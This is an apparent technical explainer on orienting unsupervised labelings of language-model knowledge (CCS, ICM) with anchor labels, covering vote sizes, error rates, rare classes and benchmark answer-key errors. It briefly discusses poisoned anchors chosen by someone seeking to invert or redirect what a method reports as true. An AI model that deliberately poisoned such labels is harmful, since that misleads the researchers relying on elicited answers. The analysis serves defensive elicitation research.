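# Orienting an unsupervised labeling when some anchor labels are wrong or poisoned

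## What an unsupervised labeling leaves undecided and how anchors settle it

An unsupervised labeling divides items into groups without using ground-truth labels, meaning answers known to be right. The items may be statements that are each true or false, or documents on several topics. The method relies on structure in the data, such as the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Some of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety. Language models increasingly work on questions that people cannot answer reliably, and researchers would like to draw out a model's own best answer without teaching it human mistakes.

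Structure can show which items belong together, but it usually does not show what the groups mean. Deciding which group is the true one, or which class each group stands for, is called orienting the labeling. This is usually done with anchor labels, or anchors, each of which labels one item using information from outside the method. Because an anchor helps decide what whole groups mean, a wrong one can cause many other items to be mislabeled.

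### Six statements and two labelings

Take six statements about the number 91:

1. 91 is a prime number.
2. 91 is not a prime number.
3. 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself.
4. 91 has no divisor other than 1 and itself.
5. 91 is a composite number.
6. 91 is not a composite number.

Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, so the statements in each pair must have opposite labels. Statements 2, 3 and 5 make the same claim, so they must share a label. Of the 64 ways to label the six statements true or false, only two meet every constraint: one makes 1, 4 and 6 true, and the other makes 2, 3 and 5 true. Choosing between them requires a fact that the constraints don't include, which is that 91 is 7 × 13.

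Each label can be written as s = +1 for true or s = −1 for false. Two labels are the same when their product is +1 and opposite when it is −1. Replacing every s by −s leaves all these products unchanged, so any rule that only compares labels with one another will accept a labeling and its mirror image equally.

A single anchor decides which group is labeled true. If somebody who has done the division marks statement 3 as true, the other five labels follow. But if somebody marks it false because 91 looks prime, all six labels are wrong, even though the grouping is still perfect.

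### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for language models called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, for each text. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" text, to remove the difference that comes only from the texts ending in different words.

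On these normalized activations φ(x) they train a probe, a small classifier that returns a probability p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). Here θ and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training uses no answers. It minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

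The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input satisfies this, so the confidence loss penalizes that solution by pushing one of the two probabilities toward zero.

Swapping the two probabilities changes neither loss. The appendix of *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives the consistency loss in the equivalent form [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², which is symmetric in the two probabilities, and the confidence loss depends only on the smaller of the two. If a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text, the consistency loss is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" has the same losses but produces the opposite answer. CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "Yes" when the average is above 0.5. The average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85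 for the first probe and (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 for the second.

The symmetry breaks slightly if an answer is instead reversed by subtracting each probability from one, which turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. This lowers the confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01, because the formula rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) regarded this as an unmotivated downward bias and corrected it by adding 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to the terms inside the minimum. The bias does not help with orientation, because swapping the two probabilities still leaves the loss unchanged.

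Farquhar and colleagues proved a stronger result for the repaired loss: one can reverse the answers to any selection of questions, leave the rest alone, and keep exactly the same loss. For 1,000 questions, the loss alone therefore leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings equally good, since each answer can be reversed independently. In practice, a linear probe uses a single direction θ for all the questions, so it cannot freely reverse individual answers. The theorem establishes that probes producing these arbitrary labelings exist, but leaves open whether a linear probe can express them or training would find them.

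Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to orient the groups without labels. If statements x and x′ land in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "x and x′" must be false. The group that contains this compound sentence is therefore the false one. The method works because "and" is not symmetric under swapping true and false, and it makes the compound sentence an anchor whose label comes from logic. It requires the model to represent the truth of compound sentences and the probe to classify them correctly. They present it as possible in principle and report no experiment.

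### Internal coherence maximization

A later method works with written labels instead of a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of "True" and "False" labels that a pretrained model finds coherent, and they call the method internal coherence maximization (ICM). A labeled dataset D gets the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. For each item, the model is given all the other items with their labels and assigns a probability to this item's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as "two different answers to one question cannot both be True". It is included because a labeling that marks every item True can be highly predictable. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and Wen and colleagues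 start with α = 50.

ICM is not fully symmetric, and a four-statement example in the paper's Appendix C shows why. Statement 1 says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 says the reverse. Statement 3 says that hacking unit tests (the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 says the reverse. If each pair must take opposite labels, four labelings remain. Two of them put honesty on the same side as hacking the tests, a combination that no concept of harmlessness the model has learned would predict. The other two are mirror images, which a rule that only compares labels could not tell apart. The model can separate them because its training text contained the words "True" and "False". It assigns a higher probability to statements 2 and 4 both being True than to both being False, so the labeling False, True, False, True scores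 higher.

Even a slight preference of this kind becomes large when summed over many labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.95 in the right orientation and 0.90 in the inverted one. The difference in P(D) is 100 × ln(0.95/0.90), or about 5.4. Multiplying by α = 50 gives about 270 points, equivalent to about 270 counted breaches of the logical rule.

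The logical rule can itself break the symmetry. If a question has one right answer and two different wrong ones, the labels True, False, False satisfy the rule that two different answers can't both be True, but the flipped labels False, True, True violate it.

Anchors are still useful. The preference depends on the model's grasp of the task, and ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tested it on a task the model had no grasp of, in which poems that mention the sun counted as better. The search is also approximate. It starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and changes labels step by step, so it may not reach the right orientation even if that orientation scores high. However, starting from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately in the one setting they tried.

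### What there is to orient

The example so far leaves one sign undecided, but a labeling can leave several. If we add six matching statements about 97 to the six about 91, no constraint connects the two numbers. Each set of six is then a block, meaning a set of items whose labels are tied to one another but not to those of other sets. Each block needs its own orientation, so a correct anchor on 91 does not orient the labels on 97. More constraints mean fewer blocks. EleutherAI's VINC-S, a method related to CCS, includes a paraphrase invariance constraint, under which statements with similar meanings should get similar probabilities. This connects items that negation alone would leave in separate blocks.

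With more than two groups, the task becomes matching groups to classes. Ten clusters of news articles can be matched to ten topic names in 10! = 3,628,800 ways.

Finally, the data may support several coherent labelings, each following a different concept. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reformulated CCS to return a ranked list of directions instead of one. They tested it on COPA, a set of questions that ask for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top direction followed sentiment, separating unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. The second predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, and they concluded that it probably encodes truth. Ordinary CCS mostly scored close to chance on COPA.

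The table lists the size of each problem and the fewest correct anchors that could solve it, assuming the groups contain no mistakes.

| Open question | Possibilities | Example | Fewest correct anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 2 | one CCS direction | 1 |
| One sign for each of B blocks | 2^B | 10 blocks: 1,024 | B, one in each block |
| Matching K groups to K classes | K! | 10 groups: 3,628,800 | K − 1, each in a different group |
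| Choosing among M candidate labelings, each with its own sign | 2M | 2 candidates: 4 | at least log₂(2M); for two candidates, 2 |

The last row depends on which items the anchors label. With two candidates, one anchor must be on an item they label the same and the other on an item they label differently. A hundred anchors on COPA questions whose sensible answer is also the pleasant one would fit sentiment and truth equally well.

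### Three ways to use anchors

The simplest way to use anchors is to wait until the unsupervised method has finished, then choose the orientation that agrees with more of them. This vote cannot move any item from one group to another, so in a two-way labeling with a single sign, the worst possible result is the wrong sign.

Anchors can also be used at the start of labeling, where they influence which groups form as well as what the groups mean. In ICM, they could replace the random starting labels, and the search may later revise them. An anchor used this way is called a seed. In a prompt, anchors can serve as worked examples for the model to continue.

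A third option is to add the anchors to the training loss. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard, unlabeled items and a supervised loss on an easy, labeled dataset. The supervised term removes the symmetry, because a probe and its mirror image no longer have the same total loss. It also pulls the probe toward whatever concept fits the easy labels. Canavan and colleagues found that the combination sometimes beat the other approaches, but not reliably.

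### How anchors go wrong

The anchor error rate, e, is the share of anchor labels that are wrong. It can be high even when the labels are consistent. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8 percent correct on the 48 training examples, so as anchors they would have had an error rate of about 0.46.

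The harm depends on how the errors arise as well as on their rate. An independent error, such as a mistyped answer, makes no other error more likely. A shared error occurs when many labelers mislabel the same item in the same way for the same reason. For example, ten people who judge 91 by its looks may all call it prime. A deliberate error comes from someone who wants to change the orientation and can choose which items to mislabel. A poisoned anchor is one mislabeled in this way.

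The damage takes two main forms. One is inversion, where the division is right but "true" and "false" are swapped. If a is the labeling accuracy, meaning the share of items labeled correctly in the correct orientation, then inversion changes the accuracy from a to 1 − a, for example from 90 percent to 10 percent. Reversing every label undoes the inversion completely.

Redirection occurs when the anchors select a labeling that follows a concept other than truth, such as what people believe or political leaning. Reversing the labels does not fix this. For example, if the other concept matches the truth on half of the items, accuracy is 50 percent in either orientation.

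Farquhar and colleagues showed how easily a rival labeling can arise. They inserted a sentence into movie reviews saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and they assigned her opinion at random. Probes trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. They caution that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the text matched. The experiment used no anchors, but anchors from labelers who copied Alice would have agreed with the probes almost everywhere, and a vote would have confirmed the probes' labeling.

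### Scores that leave orientation out

Published accuracies for CCS usually don't measure the risk of inversion, because the evaluators use the true answers to pick the direction. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes training CCS without labels and then using labels to evaluate it. Burns and colleagues compute the test-set accuracy for both ways of naming the groups and report the higher one. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call the step "truth-disambiguation". Wen and colleagues also do this for the CCS probes they compare with ICM.

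Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Reversing a probe subtracts its AUROC from 1, turning 0.8 into 0.2, so the better direction's AUROC is always at least 0.5.

The convention is reasonable for testing whether a model's activations contain the information. Judging a complete procedure requires the signed accuracy, which is the accuracy in the orientation the procedure chose. Burns and colleagues report an average of 71.2 percent for CCS over five models and ten datasets. The same probes would average 28.8 percent if every one were inverted, and an expected 50 percent if a coin toss chose each orientation. The convention also slightly overstates the accuracy of weak probes.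 On a test set of 400 items, the usual size in that study, a probe that guesses at random would average about 52 percent, because the evaluator always keeps the orientation that scores higher.

Some published accuracies are not for the better of the two directions. Schouten and Bloem list CCS accuracies as low as 45 percent, but the better of two directions on the same items can't score below 50 percent, so they must have fixed the direction in some other way. The ICM results also don't use this rule, because the method outputs the words "True" and "False", which Wen and colleagues compare with the reference answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they report 90.9 percent for ICM and 63.0 percent for CCS, and only the CCS figure uses a direction chosen with the reference answers.

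## How many anchors a majority vote needs when errors are independent

In a majority vote on the orientation, an anchor can count for the wrong side because its label is wrong or because the unsupervised method put its item in the wrong group.

### The agreement rate

As before, a is the labeling accuracy and e is the anchor error rate. Suppose the anchored items are chosen at random, and an anchor's chance of being wrong depends neither on the other anchors nor on whether the labeling is correct on that item. This last assumption fails when labelers share mistakes.

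With two classes there is only one wrong answer to give, so an anchor agrees with the correctly oriented labeling when both are right and also when both are wrong. Both are right with probability a(1 − e), and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)e. The sum is the agreement rate:

q = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A labeling with a = 0.9 and anchors with e = 0.1 give q = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

The vote works only if q is above one half. Doubling q and subtracting one gives an expression that splits into two factors:

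2q − 1 = 2a + 2e − 4ae − 1 = (2a − 1)(1 − 2e)

If an agreeing anchor counts +1 and a disagreeing one counts −1, each anchor adds 2q − 1 to the vote margin on average. This average is zero if either the labeling is no better than guessing or the anchors are right only half the time, regardless of how good the other is. If more than half of the anchors are wrong, 1 − 2e is negative and adding anchors makes inversion more likely.

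Replacing a with 1 − e and e with 1 − a leaves the agreement rate q unchanged. An agreement rate of 0.82 fits both a = 0.9 with e = 0.1 and a = 0.82 with perfect anchors (e = 0), so we can't distinguish these two cases from the agreement rate alone.

### From agreement to a number of anchors

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall below its expected value. Here the sum is the vote margin over n anchors, and its expected value is n(2q − 1). The vote can go wrong only if the margin drops to zero or below, which gives

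risk of the wrong sign ≤ exp(−n(2q − 1)²/2)

This counts a tie as a failure. For a risk of at most 5 percent, n must be at least 2 ln(20)/(2q − 1)², or about 5.99/(2q − 1)². The table applies this formula to a labeling with a = 0.9. It also lists the smallest odd number of anchors that keeps the risk under 5 percent according to the exact binomial probabilities.

| Anchor error rate e | Agreement rate q | Anchors by Hoeffding's bound | Anchors by exact calculation |
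|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 27 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 235 | 105 |

The number of anchors needed grows with the inverse square of 1 − 2e, where e is the probability that an anchor label is wrong. A low error rate therefore adds few anchors, but the number rises steeply as e approaches one half. Going from e = 0.3 to e = 0.4 halves 1 − 2e from 0.4 to 0.2, which quadruples the number of anchors needed.

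Hoeffding's bound is valid but loose. With 11 anchors and q = 0.82, the vote fails when six or more anchors disagree with the correct orientation. The exact probability of failure is about 0.7 percent, while the bound gives exp(−11 × 0.64²/2), or 10.5 percent. The bound is useful for seeing how the required number of anchors scales, but the binomial sum is better for deciding how many labels to buy.

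The risk also determines the expected signed accuracy, which is a − risk × (2a − 1). For the 11 anchors, this is 0.9 − 0.007 × 0.8, or about 89.5 percent. Each run scores either 90 percent, which happens about 993 times in 1,000, or 10 percent, which happens the other 7 times.

Weaker labelings need more anchors. At 71.2 percent accuracy, the average that Burns and colleagues report for CCS under the better orientation, the bound gives 34 perfect anchors, or 53 if a tenth of them are wrong. The blog-post annotators in Wen and colleagues' study were right 53.8 percent of the time. Anchors that poor would be nearly useless, since the bound gives about 1,620 of them even if their errors were independent and the labeling had a = 0.9.

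### How fast the risk falls

Research on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, studied data that mix two known distributions in known proportions, where only labels can show which distribution belongs to which class. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate a later theorem by Castelli and Cover, in which the proportions are unknown too. For u unlabeled and l labeled examples it gives

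excess error = O(1/u) + exp(−Dl + o(l)), with D = −ln( 2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(p₁(x)p₂(x)) dx )

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. The two classes have densities p₁ and p₂, and η is the share of items in one of them. The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The term o(l) is small compared with l, and the result holds when u grows fast enough relative to l. The first term shrinks only as 1/u as unlabeled examples are added, while each labeled example multiplies the second by a roughly constant factor below one, which is the "exponential value" in the 1995 paper's title.

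The same formula applies to the vote. Suppose the classes are equally common and we know only each item's group, which is right with probability a. The expression inside the logarithm is then 2√(a(1 − a)), or 0.6 for a = 0.9. Ten correct anchors reduce the second term to about 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006.

The theorem concerns correct labels, but independent errors are easy to add. Hellman and Raviv's *Error Probability, Equivocation, and Chernoff Bound* shows that the error of the best decision from n independent observations is at most a constant times the nth power of a fixed number. For the anchor vote, that number is 2√(q(1 − q)). With a = 0.9, it rises from 0.6 for perfect anchors to 0.77 at e = 0.1, 0.95 at e = 0.3 and 0.99 at e = 0.4. The risk still falls exponentially, but at e = 0.4 each additional anchor reduces it by only about one percent. For 11 anchors at q = 0.82, this bound on the risk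 is 2.8 percent, closer to the exact 0.7 percent than Hoeffding's bound of 10.5 percent.

Sinha and Belkin show that if the model fitted to the unlabeled data is slightly wrong, labeled examples reduce the excess error exponentially only down to a floor set by the size of the mismatch. Beyond that, labeled examples must be used to correct the boundary between the groups, and the excess error falls only as 1/√l, where l is the number of labeled examples. A majority vote cannot get below the floor, because its anchors only choose the labeling's sign. If the correctly oriented labeling is 90 percent accurate, more anchors cannot improve it. Once the sign is reliably correct, further labels are more useful for correcting the groups.

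### Stopping at a vote margin

Someone who labels anchors one at a time need not fix the number in advance. If the two orientations were equally likely at the start, each anchor that agrees with an orientation multiplies the odds in its favor by q/(1 − q), and each that disagrees divides the odds by the same factor. Agreements and disagreements cancel in pairs, so only the vote margin d remains:

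odds that the leading orientation is correct = (q/(1 − q))^d

For q = 0.82 the factor is 4.56. The risk of choosing the wrong sign is 18 percent with a margin of 1, 4.6 percent with a margin of 2 and 1.05 percent with a margin of 3. A margin of 4 lowers it to 0.23 percent, so a rule that stops once the risk is below 1 percent stops at 4. When agreement is weaker, the same rule needs a larger margin, 7 for q = 0.66 and 15 for q = 0.58.

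The mathematics comes from the study of juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the first jury theorem to Condorcet, who in 1785 considered groups choosing between two answers. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, examines Condorcet's formula for the probability that a majority is right. That probability depends on each juror's competence and the margin between the two sides, but not on the size of the jury or the proportion in the majority. If every juror has the same known competence, a 4 to 0 vote is therefore as convincing as a 52 to 48 vote.

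Stopping at a margin saves labels. With q = 0.82, stopping when one orientation leads by 4 takes 6.2 anchors on average, while a vote with a fixed number of anchors needs 15 for about the same risk. The odds formula can also include prior evidence. If the unsupervised method already favors one orientation, and its odds of being right are 9 to 1 based on past experience, a margin of 2 in the same direction raises those odds to about 187 to 1.

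This rule requires knowing q, the probability that an anchor label is correct. Stopping at a margin of 4 on the assumption that q = 0.82 carries a 22 percent risk of choosing the wrong orientation if q is really 0.58. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, replace the fixed competence with a uniform prior and update it on the votes. The probability that the majority is right then depends on jury size as well as the margin.

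If q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, a vote of 4 to 0 leaves a risk of error of about 3 percent, while a vote of 52 to 48 leaves about 35 percent, even though both have a margin of 4. The closer vote suggests that q is barely above one half, where a margin of 4 is weak evidence. Anyone using the stopping rule without a reliable estimate of q should therefore also check the proportion of anchors that agree. At q = 0.82, about 82 of 100 anchors should agree, and a result near 50 is a sign that the assumption is wrong.

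### Rare classes

A plain vote can need very many anchors when one class is rare, even if the labeling is useful. Take 1,000 items, 50 of them positive, and a labeling that marks 500 items as positive. It catches 45 of the 50 positives, so the other 455 marked items are negatives:

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive items | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Negative items | 455 | 495 | 950 |

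The labeling is right on 45 + 495 = 540 items. With perfect anchors on random items, q is 0.54 and 2q − 1 is 0.08. Hoeffding's bound then gives about 940 anchors for a 5 percent risk of choosing the wrong sign. The exact number is about 420, which is still a lot of labels for one binary choice.

Random anchors carry little information because 95 percent of them are negative, and the labeling divides the negatives almost evenly. Positives are far more informative because 90 percent of them lie in the marked half. If half of the anchors came from each class, q would be the average of 0.9 and 495/950, or about 0.71, and the bound would give 34 anchors.

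Weighting the anchors would also help. A positive anchor changes the odds between the two orientations by a factor of 45/5 = 9, but a negative one changes them by only 495/455, or about 1.09. On a logarithmic scale, one positive anchor is worth about 26 negative ones. *On the significance of the absolute margin* allows that the margin rule can fail if jurors are not equally reliable in both directions. This exception applies with a rare class, where it matters which anchors agree as well as how many.

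One way to draw equally from both classes without already knowing them is to label random items until 17 positives turn up, which takes 340 labels on average, and then keep those 17 and a random 17 of the negatives. Looking for positives only among the marked items would be quicker but useless, because every positive found there automatically agrees with the labeling.

This solution depends heavily on clean labels. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, 4.5 percent of random items are correctly labeled positives and 9.5 percent are negatives mislabeled as positive, so only about a third of the apparent positives are real. The bound for a sample split evenly by these noisy labels rises from 34 to about 340 anchors. With the same error rate, the bound for a sample split evenly by the true classes would be only 53.

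A second solution is to label 50 random items from the marked half and 50 from the unmarked half, which can be told apart without labels, and call the half with more positives the positive one. The positive rates are 9 percent and 1 percent, so the expected counts are 4.5 and 0.5, and the comparison is tied or wrong about 4 percent of the time. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the apparent rates move closer together, to 17.2 and 10.8 percent, and the comparison needs roughly 160 items from each half.

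*Cluster-aware Semi-supervised Learning* (Dong, Lei and colleagues, 2023) also recommends drawing labels cluster by cluster when classes differ in size. With random draws, finding the first example of a class that makes up 1 percent of the data takes 100 labels on average. The paper proves that drawing a number of labels proportional to log K from each predicted cluster is enough to find all K classes, as long as each cluster consists mostly of one class. For ten clusters in which at most a tenth of the items belong to other classes, its formula gives three labels per cluster for a 95 percent chance of finding every class. The paper's condition fails in the example above, where the marked half is only 9 percent positive. Comparing the two halves still works there because it requires only that one half contain more positives than the other.

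### More than two classes

With K groups and K classes, the anchors have to match groups to classes instead of choosing a sign. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, analyze this problem for groups from a mixture model of the unlabeled data. The model has K components, where component b has weight λ_b and density f_b. Each component's region is where its weighted density λ_b f_b is largest, and labeled samples determine which class each region represents. Dan and colleagues allow the fitted model to differ from the true one, so a region may contain items from several classes.

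They study two ways to find the matching. The majority-vote estimator gives each region the class that is most common among the anchors inside it. The maximum-likelihood estimator considers whole one-to-one matchings π, and picks the one under which the anchors x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ are most probable:

choose π to maximize Σᵢ ln( λ_π(yᵢ) · f_π(yᵢ)(xᵢ) )

The methods differ most for anchors near a border between regions. Suppose an image labeled "4" lies just inside a region that mostly contains nines. The majority vote counts it as a full vote for calling that region "4". Under maximum likelihood, the image only slightly favors giving the label "4" to that region over the neighboring one, because the two densities are similar at that point. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best matching in time that grows as K³, whereas trying all matchings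 would be infeasible for large K.

The majority vote succeeds only under a gap condition. In each region, take the expected share of anchors with the right class and subtract the expected share of the most common wrong class. The gap Δ is the smallest of these differences over all regions, and it must be positive. If the region with the fewest anchors has m of them, Dan and colleagues prove that

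probability that the whole matching is right ≥ 1 − 2K² exp(−2Δ²m/9)

For ten classes, a gap of 0.8 and a 5 percent risk, this gives 59 anchors in each region. The maximum-likelihood estimator also has a gap condition, based on expected log-likelihood, but Dan and colleagues found that gap hard to bound without further assumptions.

The rare-class example violates the gap condition. The right class for the marked half is "positive", but positives make up 9 percent of that half and negatives 91 percent, so the gap is −0.82. A region-by-region vote would call both halves negative, and adding anchors would make that result more likely.

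When the gap stays constant and the regions are equally likely, a number of random anchors proportional to K log K suffices. Dan and colleagues compare this with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see each of K equally likely types at least once. The average is about 29 draws for ten types and 519 for a hundred. If the groups are perfect and the anchors correct, the last group needs no anchor because only one class is left, and the average for ten groups falls to about 19 anchors. Someone who picks one anchor per group needs only nine.

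The guarantees are conservative. For ten equally likely regions, Δ = 0.8 and a 5 percent risk, the general formula for random anchors gives about 1,540 anchors. Dan and colleagues needed far fewer in experiments, where they generated mixtures with 2, 4, 9 or 16 classes, drew up to 99 labeled samples and recorded how often each estimator recovered the whole matching in 50 repetitions. They also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested a version in which each label had a 10 percent chance of being changed to a wrong one.

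Maximum likelihood performed best by a wide margin. Dan and colleagues report near-perfect recovery with fewer than 20 labeled samples on the artificial data and fewer than 40 on MNIST. The hardest artificial cases, with 16 classes, needed more, and only maximum likelihood recovered the matching more than half of the time in those cases. It also handled overlapping classes and a misfitted model better. In a separate test on two heavily overlapping bell curves, the majority vote needed about four times as many samples as maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood requires densities, though, so a method that outputs only "True" or "False" has to use the majority vote.

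The effect of wrong anchors on the majority vote follows from a short derivation. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. If a class has a true share p in some region, its share among the anchor labels there is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p) · e/(K − 1) = p · (1 − eK/(K − 1)) + e/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one share is subtracted from another. The noise therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − eK/(K − 1). For two classes this is the factor 1 − 2e from the agreement formula. Since the required number of anchors per region grows as 1/Δ², noise raises it as follows:

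| Anchor error rate e | Gap factor, 2 classes | Anchors needed | Gap factor, 10 classes | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.6 times as many | 0.89 | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 6.3 times | 0.67 | 2.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 25 times | 0.56 | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | the vote inverts | 0.33 | 9 times |

A majority vote tolerates much more noise with ten classes than with two because the wrong labels are split among the nine other classes. With symmetric errors, the correct class remains the most common label until 90 percent of the labels are wrong. The MNIST test was mild because its 10 percent error rate reduces the gap between the correct class and each other class by only a ninth.

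The extra tolerance disappears if all the errors give the same wrong label. Suppose that labelers who misread a four always call it a nine. In a region that contains only fours, a share 1 − e of the labels are then "4" and a share e are "9". The gap is 1 − 2e, as with two classes, so the vote fails once half of the labels are wrong.

### Many blocks

When a labeling consists of several blocks, each block needs its own vote. Rigollet's *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* describes the same procedure for clusters of data points, first estimating the clusters and then giving all points in a cluster the same label. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, notes that a majority vote within each known cluster recovers Castelli and Cover's exponential rate.

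The risk of inverting any one block falls exponentially with its number of anchors, but the risk that at least one block is inverted grows with the number of blocks. With q = 0.82 and five anchors per block, each block has a 4.4 percent chance of being inverted. Across ten blocks, the chance that at least one is inverted is 1 − 0.956¹⁰, or about 36 percent.

To keep the total risk at 5 percent, it is enough to allow each of B blocks a risk of 0.05/B. Hoeffding's bound then gives 2 ln(20B)/(2q − 1)² anchors per block:

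| Blocks | Anchors per block, Hoeffding | Anchors per block, exact | Total, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 26 | 13 | 130 |
| 100 | 38 | 21 | 2,100 |

The number of anchors needed per block grows only with the logarithm of B, so most of the total comes from repeating the vote in each block. Since the blocks can be identified without labels, one can draw the same number of anchors from each. Drawing at random from the whole collection would leave small blocks with too few.

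Requiring every block to be right may be stricter than necessary. If ten blocks are equally large and a = 0.9, inverting one block lowers the overall accuracy from 90 to 82 percent. With five anchors per block, or 50 labels in total, the expected signed accuracy is about 86.5 percent, which may be good enough for that number of labels.

With the stopping rule, the strict version needs fewer anchors on average. At q = 0.82, requiring a margin of 4 in each of ten blocks takes about 62 anchors on average, compared with 130 for votes of fixed size, and leaves a total risk of about 2.3 percent.

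## When labelers share the same mistake

The calculations so far assumed that errors in the anchor labels are independent. On hard material, people often make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbooks or rely on the same rule of thumb. Adding more labelers then doesn't outvote the mistake, because the new labelers make it too.

### How often expert labels are wrong

Recent audits of AI benchmarks have measured the quality of expert labels. A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key. The key is like a set of anchors because people supply it from outside and users of the test treat it as correct.

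FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Errors were about as common in the three easier tiers, where Epoch corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed 5 (43 percent), as in the hardest tier, where it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7 (38 percent). Earlier estimates had been 7 to 10 percent, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. The higher figure followed an AI-assisted review. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

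These errors mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. We would expect wrong keys on open-ended questions to lower scores, because a model that solves the problem gets marked wrong, and a model that fails is unlikely to give the same wrong number as the key.

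The way a benchmark is built can also raise its share of wrong keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from subject experts and rejected any question that leading language models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models answer 80 percent of the other questions correctly but match a wrong key only 2 percent of the time. Of every 1,000 submissions, 190 questions with good keys and 49 with wrong keys survive, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5 to about 20 percent.

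Two rounds of human review followed this filter, but many errors remained. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, judged about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. The benchmark's organizers later did their own check and found 18 percent. The gap shows that experts also disagree about what counts as an error.

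In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many defects were in the wording of a question or the explanation of its answer, so the share revised, 46 percent, is not the rate of wrong answers. On questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, the revision raised the accuracy of eight models by 30 to 40 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 10 points overall. Here too, the defects had mostly caused good answers to be marked wrong.

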